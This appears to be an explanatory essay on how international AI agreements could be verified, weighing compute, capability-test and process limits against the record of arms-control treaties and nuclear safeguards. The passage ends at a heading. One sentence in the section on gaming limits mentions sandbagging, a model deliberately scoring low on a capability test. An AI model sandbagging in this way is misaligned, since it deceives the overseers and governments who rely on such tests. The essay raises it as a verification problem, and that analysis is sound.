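# What an AI agreement should verify: computing power, capability test results or development practices

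## What must an AI agreement be able to check?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as those that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually because they would expose a violation. Nuclear negotiators have had decades to refine such methods, but the work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is only a few years old, and no treaty yet limits how powerful a model a state may build.

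Developers train a large AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, over several months. Running the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that the dangers of easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI could bring even rival powers to an agreement. They add that an unverified promise would probably not hold, because a state that restrains itself alone weakens its own AI industry and may still suffer the same harm from its rival's systems.

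### Provers and verifiers

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the US research organisation RAND, use two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party trying to show that it complies and "verifier" for the party checking. A government can act as prover for every company on its territory, and the verifier can be another government or an outside agency. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually has to be both prover and verifier. The prover periodically declares how it has used its computing power, the verifier checks the declaration, and evidence of a breach goes to whoever can act on it. Punishment is separate from verification, much as it is under nuclear rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges whether states comply with those rules and leaves the response to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

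If a company declares a model together with its training data and code, an inspector can in principle confirm that the code and data produced the model, and then run tests on it. For undeclared work, the verifier has nothing to inspect and must instead show that no such work exists. Baker and colleagues split that task into accounting for everything the known data centres did and ruling out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. If the verifier can confirm all of these claims, compliance follows logically, at least for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. Their scheme does not cover smaller projects.

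A prover who wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. This rule of thumb leaves out a prover who spreads small violations over several points. Even an excellent test of declared models is worth little if the verifier would never notice an undeclared one. The same applies to the reports that developers in the European Union, the United States and China already have to make about their systems. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

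Watching from a distance is not enough either. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the party being checked takes part. Unilateral methods can show roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and electricity, but they cannot reliably show what the chips are computing, which is what most proposed AI rules concern.

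### From a goal to a rule

An inspector could not measure compliance with a rule like "Do not build dangerous AI", and two governments could sign it in good faith and still disagree about whether a particular model breaks it. To make the rule checkable, they have to specify a property, a way of establishing it and a limit. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a model trained with fewer than X operations and a model that scores below Y on a specific risk evaluation. A verifier can also check a pledge to stop work on a suspect model by looking for what a violation would leave behind. Further training would produce a new model with higher performance and a history that shows the extra training, and further use would produce new outputs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) likewise turn the aim of preventing the premature development of superintelligence into restrictions on the scale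 of AI training and on certain kinds of research.

Verifying compliance with such a rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. Baker and colleagues' report is about checking compliance, and they call writing rules that meet the policy concern an important unsolved problem. Even if a verifier confirmed that a model was trained with fewer than X operations, the model could still be dangerous because its developers had found a more efficient way to train it.

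The verifiable quantity is what the parties agree to limit or require, in a form that another party can check. There are three main kinds. An input limit restricts the resources that go into a model, above all computing power. An output limit restricts the capabilities that the finished model shows in tests. A process limit governs how people develop the model, for instance by requiring human approval for certain steps or evidence of safety before release.

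Suppose that two rival states agree that neither will build a model able to carry out AI research unaided. They fear that such a model could speed up the making of its own successors beyond anyone's ability to check them. The demand has some support inside the industry. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The two states could write their promise on any of the three bases:

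| Basis | Clause | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Neither state shall allow anyone on its territory to train a model with more than N floating-point operations. | The operations that went into each model, and the absence of other large training runs |
| Output | Neither state shall allow anyone on its territory to keep or use a model that scores above Y, without human help, on an agreed set of AI research tasks. | The model's true score, and the absence of untested models |
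| Process | Each state shall require its developers to have a named person approve every AI training experiment, and to open the records to an auditor whom both states accept. | That the approvals took place and meant something, and that no experiments went unrecorded |

None of the three clauses is the promise itself. Each is a stand-in for it, and the choice between them depends on three tests.

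Measurability is how accurately and how early an outsider can determine the quantity. Computing operations add up during training, so a verifier with the right access could notice an oversized run before it ends. A score on research tasks, however, is available only once there is a model to test.

Gaming means meeting the letter of a limit while defeating its purpose, or falsifying the measurement. A developer might divide one large training run into pieces that each fall under N. A model might deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The person named in the process clause might approve experiments without reviewing them.

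Risk tracking is how closely changes in the quantity follow changes in the danger. The output clause looks strongest here in principle, because it refers to the ability that the two states fear. But this advantage depends on the quality of the tests, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours international limits, concedes in its *Summary* (2026) that evaluating the capacities of frontier AI is still difficult.

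### How good detection has to be

No verification system catches all cheating, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that none has to. The verifier needs to detect cheating "reliably enough and quickly enough" that a secret effort would probably be discovered before it succeeded, with time left to respond.

They derive this standard from a model of two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period the cheat pays a cost *k* and has a probability *λ* of success. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement can deter cheating when

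*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the joint gain from having an agreement, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *W* is what the cheating state can expect once it has the new weapon, *V* is what it can expect after detection and punishment, and *δ* is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the reward the cheating state would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

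The chance of detection needed to deter a secret effort can depend heavily on how quickly the effort could succeed. As an invented example, let *S* be 5, *W* − *V* 10, *k* 0.2 and *δ* 0.95. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, a 6% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 50%, the verifier needs to detect 92% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. The detection needed also depends on how much a violator would gain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons can be monitored less closely than a limit of zero, because a hidden violation shifts the balance of power more when the other side has none.

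The agreement on research models looks more like the limit of zero, because one hidden model could matter a great deal and its owner could easily copy it. A verifier who learns of the model only after training may have very little time left to respond, so it matters how early, as well as how precisely, each quantity can be measured.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals would all save money if they agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman ask why such deals are rare. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always open its territory far enough to prove that it complies. In their model, if openness had no side effects, some workable agreement would exist however strong the temptation to cheat.

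Inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to check. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. This improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and it cannot convincingly promise never to exploit that advantage. An agreement therefore needs enough openness for the inspecting state to rely on the inspected state, but not so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. If the first condition requires more openness than the second allows, the two states make no deal, even though both would have been better off with one.

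Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's regime had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction concerned sites tied to his survival. He lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

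Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to cap large warships, which took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, which were harder to check. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspection could have shown what they were making. Britain refused such inspection, partly because the Admiralty feared it would reveal stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level".

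The Cold War cases can be compared more closely because the same two rivals failed and then succeeded. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could monitor compliance. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections in the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The demand failed, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

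This is strong evidence that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, and other scholars have put more of the blame on domestic politics. Stated fears can also be exaggerated. By the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. The severity of the trade-off is partly a judgement that leaders can revise.

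The severity of the problem also depends on what else inspectors could see at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which happens slowly at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. The second ban needs more intrusive checks in more sensitive places. AI has features of both. Large data centres are easy to spot, but their chips hold model weights, training methods and users' data, and some may be working for intelligence agencies. Of the three clauses on research models, the input clause probably needs the least disclosure, since a total of operations need not reveal what the operations were for. To check the process clause, an auditor would have to read the research records, which contain a developer's most valuable methods.

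Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. On that basis, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have so far discussed more modest measures. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its agenda was to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury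 Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). That is a process limit, and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" even after five years of effort. Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have started on the groundwork. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure, but caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity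 and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research and testing.

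## Which weapons did arms treaties count, and what happened to the things they did not count?

Governments sign arms treaties because they fear an opponent's fighting power, which nobody can measure directly. Negotiators have therefore limited things they can measure, such as the weight of a warship or the number of missile silos. Other agreements restricted nuclear materials or the size of test explosions, but the treaties below limited the weapons themselves, and each left some part of fighting power unrestricted.

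### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total displacement of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It was a sensible stand-in for strength, because thicker armour, larger guns and more powerful engines all make a ship heavier. The treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and to guns with a calibre, or barrel width, of at most 16 inches.

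Cruisers, the next class down, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. All five navies then built cruisers at or close to 10,000 tons, larger than most of those in service at the time. The navies were now competing in cruisers instead of battleships, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan signed a second treaty, in London, that limited total cruiser tonnage as well.

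The naval agreements of 1919 to 1935 relied heavily on tonnage but "provided no reliable method of verifying compliance", according to *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010). The parties told each other the displacement of their new battleships and carriers, but no inspector had the right to confirm the figures. Spies and newspapers could count ships, but weight was harder to judge because much of it was armour and machinery inside the hull. Japan and Germany built ships well over their limits. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons by a tenth or more, and Germany, under a later agreement with Britain, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced over 40,000. Thielmann also blames the other governments, which lacked the resolve to enforce the limits, so better measurement would have helped only if someone had been prepared to act on it.

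### SALT I and the missile launcher

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit missile launchers, which they could count from orbit. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the launchers of long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads.

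A silo stays where it is and takes a long time to build, so a satellite can photograph it repeatedly. Under the agreement, reprinted by the National Academies, each side was to check the other by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other sensors. Both governments also promised not to interfere with those sensors or hide things from them. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT" in a speech quoted by The Space Review. Satellites could not show how many warheads sat on top of a missile in its silo. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, concludes that the negotiators limited launchers partly because launchers were what each side could monitor.

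The number of warheads per missile was about to change. In 1968, American engineers had begun flight tests of missiles carrying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads at separate targets. Outsiders could detect these tests, but once a missile was in its silo they could not tell whether it carried one warhead or several. Each side could therefore have checked a test ban from a distance, but the ban had to come before either side had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. After that, only inspectors on the other side's territory could have checked how many warheads each missile carried.

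Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to use that opportunity. In 1969 he proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. He warned President Nixon that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon, who hoped that MIRVs would preserve an American lead, did not let him put the plan to the Soviet side. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reconstructs the dispute from American archives.

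In 1970 the White House offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and required on-site inspection. Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added the inspection requirement so that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment, allowed testing and excluded inspectors. It would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, the only activity that outsiders could observe. Whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's original plan is unknown. The limits of satellites explain why the treaty counted silos, but they do not fully explain why it did not restrict warheads.

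Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, estimated the forces on each side year by year. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine missiles gives these totals:

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
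| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

Between 1972 and 1979 the number of American launchers did not change, but the number of warheads on them grew by 80%. The Soviet Union tripled its warheads with 17% more launchers. It could add those launchers because the freeze let each side finish ones already under construction and replace old land-based missiles with submarine missiles. The number of American warheads had already more than doubled before the signing, so the agreement cannot have caused all of the growth. Some of the Soviet figures are assumptions, because Norris and Cochran often had to count a missile as carrying the most warheads it could.

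Bombers were also free of limits, but the number of weapons they carried showed no similar growth for a decade. Norris and Cochran estimate that American bombers carried 3,845 weapons in 1972 and 3,384 in 1982, and that the Soviet number hardly changed. The American number then rose to 5,241 by 1987, as the air force fitted bombers with a new generation of cruise missiles. An uncounted quantity seems to grow when a new technology makes growth easy and someone wants more of it. AI developers may be in that position if an agreement limits their computing power but not how much capability they get from each operation.

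### Did the launcher limit fail?

Kieninger thinks that it did, and that it left both countries less safe. He writes that SALT I "spurred the arms race" because it confined competition to technology, where Kissinger believed the United States had an advantage. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten several silos, so the side that fires first gains a large advantage. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history records that a couple of hundred accurate, heavy Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the American Minuteman force.

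*Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of signing, makes the opposite case. The United States had no programme under way to build more launchers, while Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet navy would have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, but the agreement capped it at 62. On this view, the United States gave up launchers it was not going to build and obtained a limit on a force that was still growing.

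It is hard to know what the Soviet Union would have built without the agreement. By Norris and Cochran's figures, it added more than 230 land-based launchers a year between 1966 and 1971, but only 36 in 1972. The land-based build-up was already slowing when Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed, and even according to the briefing notes, the Soviet leadership may not have intended to add more. There is a stronger case that the submarine limit restrained building, because the submarine programme was still expanding.

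The agreements also protected satellites from interference, so each side could reliably count the other's launchers, and later negotiators could build on that. The ABM Treaty shows how well this could work when the visible objects were also the dangerous ones. It limited interceptor launchers and large radars, and Thielmann credits long diplomatic pressure with getting the Soviet Union to dismantle an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Interim Agreement limited only one component of destructive power, not the total, and made that component countable. Even this partial limit seems worth having, though Smith's plan would have achieved much more if Moscow had agreed to it.

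### SALT II, START I and counting rules

The next treaties limited warheads without requiring anyone to look inside the silos. They used a counting rule, which converts what the other side can observe into the number that the treaty limits. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, a missile type counted as a multiple-warhead missile if either side had ever flight-tested it with MIRVs, even if it had also flown with a single warhead. The treaty text, in the National Academies' reprint, applied the same principle to launchers and counted every silo in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the limit on multiple-warhead launchers. Lowenthal gives that limit as 1,200, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

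Observers counted the warheads that missiles released in flight tests. The American and Soviet governments recorded the highest number for each type of missile in a shared list, which gave the Soviet SS-18 ten warheads and the American Minuteman III seven. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before anyone could rely on it, and that the United States could observe enough of them.

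In practice, according to the United States, each Minuteman III carried only three. Lowenthal worked out what a strict rule, which charged every missile with its tested maximum, would do under President Reagan's 1982 proposal to allow each side 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles:

- Actual load: 550 missiles × 3 warheads = 1,650
- Tested maximum: 550 missiles × 7 warheads = 3,850

Under the first count, the whole force fits within the limit with 850 warheads to spare. Under the second, the United States could keep at most 357 Minuteman IIIs and no other land-based missiles. The second rule means the verifier doesn't have to trust a statement about what is in the silo. But Lowenthal pointed out that if a missile is counted as carrying seven warheads, the state has a reason to install seven. He also worried that much smaller missile forces would make a first strike more tempting by giving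 an attacker fewer targets.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the United States kept observing parts of it and withdrew a missile submarine in 1985 to stay under its ceiling. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) also limited warheads, allowing each side 6,000 on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s, at ten warheads each, counted as 3,080. START I allowed 154 of these heavy missiles, which cut the count to 1,540.

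During a flight test, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, called telemetry. The Soviet Union had encrypted some of these signals in the 1970s. START I banned encryption, with a few exceptions, and required each side to give the other copies of its recordings. Thielmann also counts twelve kinds of on-site inspection. In one, inspectors looked at a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

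After the Cold War, the warhead count under START I became too high, the opposite of the error in SALT I. The United States and Russia removed warheads from their missiles, but the numbers attributed to them did not fall to match. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) reports that in July 2009 the treaty's accounts credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads when it deployed about 2,200. For Russia, the accounts showed almost 3,900, against an estimated 2,600 to 2,700. An overcount like this is safe for the verifier because it does not hide any weapons on the missiles, but the number no longer describes the forces it is supposed to limit.

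### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of assigning a fixed number to each missile type. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. Inspectors could make ten visits a year to count the warheads on deployed missiles. Missiles of the same type could therefore carry different numbers of warheads and still be counted correctly, which suited the US Navy because it planned to vary the loads on its submarines.

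A bomber counted as one warhead, although American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, estimated in March 2010 what this rule left out:

| | Estimated actual warheads | Counted under New START | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

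The rule omitted about a fifth of the American warheads and a third of the Russian ones. The 1,310 omitted warheads were more than all the other nuclear-armed states then had combined. Kristensen noted that the 36 bombers at Russia's Engels air base would count as 36 warheads even if the base's bunkers held hundreds.

Pifer explains the rule by noting that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so inspectors would have found none to count. American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted real numbers, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Neither account explains why the negotiators counted each bomber as one weapon. Kristensen objected that they could have attributed ten or twelve to each bomber without inspecting the bunkers. The low figure did fit an American preference, which Pifer traces back some 40 years,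 for treating bombers leniently because they are slow and can be recalled.

The previous treaty, signed in 2002, had shown that counting rules affect what armed forces do. Under it, the United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases, and it moved many of them to central depots. New START removed that incentive by counting only the aircraft. By early 2026, up to 800 weapons were available for American bombers, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*, and crews could load those already at the bases within days or weeks. This figure measures what the United States could deploy and does not show that the rule made the stock grow.

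Both countries could also add warheads to missiles that had empty spaces. FAS estimates that the United States could raise the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to about 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Pifer had presented the American reserve in 2010 as insurance against Russian cheating, but it looks like a threat to Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) cites testimony in which American officials complained that Russia was also developing new kinds of long-range weapons outside the treaty and expanding its shorter-range arsenal.

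New START mostly succeeded in limiting the weapons it counted. Russia and the United States both made the required reductions by February 2018. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States stopped sending its own data in response. American officials still judged, from satellites and other remote sources, that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Without the data exchanges, the United States could probably have detected a large violation but was unsure about a small one.

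New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but gave no formal answer in time. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. American officials wanted a broader agreement. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026".

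In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin then agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They stated a purpose but set no number that anyone could verify.

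### The INF Treaty and a limit of zero

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the counting problem by banning a whole class of weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspectors visited bases and factories to check.

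A ban is easier to verify than a ceiling because finding a single weapon proves a violation. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, an inspector has to find 501 and be sure of not having counted any of them twice. A ceiling also permits missile production, flight tests and crew training. Lowenthal observed in 1982 that both sides would go on making missiles for tests and replacements, and that nobody could tell from outside what a factory was producing. Under a ban, none of these activities has a lawful purpose, so a trace of any of them is evidence of a violation.

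The advantage of a ban shrinks when a permitted object resembles the banned one. The INF negotiators needed their factory sensor because the Soviet plant also made longer-range missiles that remained legal. A ban on AI models that can do research unaided would be hard to verify for the same reason, since two sets of model weights look alike from outside whatever the models can do. A ban also makes a violation more dangerous to miss, even though it makes one easier to prove, as Coe and Vaynman pointed out.

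The INF Treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships and aircraft, even those with the same range as the ground-launched missiles it banned. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. There is still no limit on sea-launched cruise missiles, and Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, expect that trying to include them in a successor to New START would present "insurmountable challenges". They propose that the United States and Russia instead tell each other confidentially, twice a year, how many they have deployed. These declarations would not cap the missiles, but they could keep either side from building more in response to an overestimate of the other's stockpile.

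## How did treaties limit materials, test results and conduct?

Besides limiting the number of finished weapons, governments have restricted the materials that go into them, the size of test explosions, and the purposes for which anyone may work with dangerous substances. These restrictions are the closest precedents for input, output and process limits on AI.

### Nuclear material accounting

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept the right to produce nuclear fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks where the material goes. It measures the material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium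 it is 8 kg. For uranium it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction and makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (20% or more uranium-235) and 75 kg if it is not.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. In states where it has not yet ruled out undeclared work, the IAEA has aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month target is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert the metals, so a state could have the components ready before an inspection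 that took place on schedule.

Inspectors check the operator's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse. At the end of each period they compare the amount that should be in the plant with the amount that is there:

*Material unaccounted for* = (*P*<sub>B</sub> + *X* − *Y*) − *P*<sub>E</sub>

*P*<sub>B</sub> is the stock at the beginning, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *P*<sub>E</sub> is the stock at the end. If the material consists of countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas rarely get exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

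Even a 1% measurement error can be too large. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, one standard deviation is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors set the alarm to go off falsely 5% of the time, it will detect a diversion of 8 kg only about 26% of the time. At a plant that handles 100 kg, the same loss would be eight standard deviations and almost certain to be detected. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent counts.

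Critics think the thresholds are too high. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument for cutting the values by a factor of about eight. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of money. The current figure therefore seems to reflect budget limits as well as physics.

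Accounting also covers only the material that inspectors know about. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts how inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to the sites they had been inspecting. Many governments have since accepted wider inspections intended to find undeclared work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states that year, but could conclude this only for declared material in another 61.

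### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the talks this was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), and the aim was about a year.

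Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and engineers measure their output in separative work units. The Washington Institute put the work needed to get from natural uranium to a bomb's worth at about 5,000 units. Iran's basic machine, the IR-1, did between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. The breakout time in years is therefore:

5,000 ÷ (number of machines × units per machine per year)

| IR-1 machines running | At 1 unit a year | At 0.75 units a year |
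|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.7 months | 8.9 months |
| 6,104 (the most Iran could install) | 9.8 months | 13.1 months |
| 5,060 (the most Iran could use for enrichment) | 11.9 months | 15.8 months |

The middle column closely matches the estimates in the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* also says one unit a year seems a reasonable assumption, partly because Iran had little reason to hide better performance.

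A cap on centrifuges alone would have achieved little, because most of the enrichment work comes at the start. The Washington Institute estimated that with 9,000 centrifuges and its existing stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%, Iran could have broken out in three months instead of six or seven. The deal therefore limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kg for 15 years. That much uranium gas contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* attributes the one-year margin to the stockpile and centrifuge limits together.

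Iran could also have got around the cap by using better centrifuges. If each machine did five times as much work, 5,060 of them would need less than two and a half months. The deal's text, in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, let Iran use only the IR-1 for production and run only small tests of named advanced models. For two of those models, Iran had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted gas flowed back together and the tests yielded no enriched uranium. Iran also had to stop enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant for 15 years and rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would make little plutonium.

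The one-year breakout time was only an estimate, and some of what it omitted made the deal look weaker than it was. It covered the production of material but not the building of a bomb, which would take more time, and such estimates often assume the worst case, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* notes. Other omissions were more serious. The estimate assumed that Iran had no secret centrifuges. The limits also loosened with time, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected breakout time to fall to four months by year 13. The deal did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles.

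The deal worked as intended while both sides observed it. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran complied. In January 2019 US intelligence agencies still judged that the deal had extended Iran's breakout time to about a year. Iran then exceeded the limits, and by December 2020 its breakout time was down to three or four months. Early in 2021 it also stopped letting inspectors monitor its production of centrifuges. After air strikes on the known enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran Watch calculated that Iran would have more than 1,300 unused advanced centrifuges if it had made just 10% more machines than it installed at those sites. Returning to those sites would not show inspectors whether Iran made extra machines, because they lack four years of factory records.

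### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

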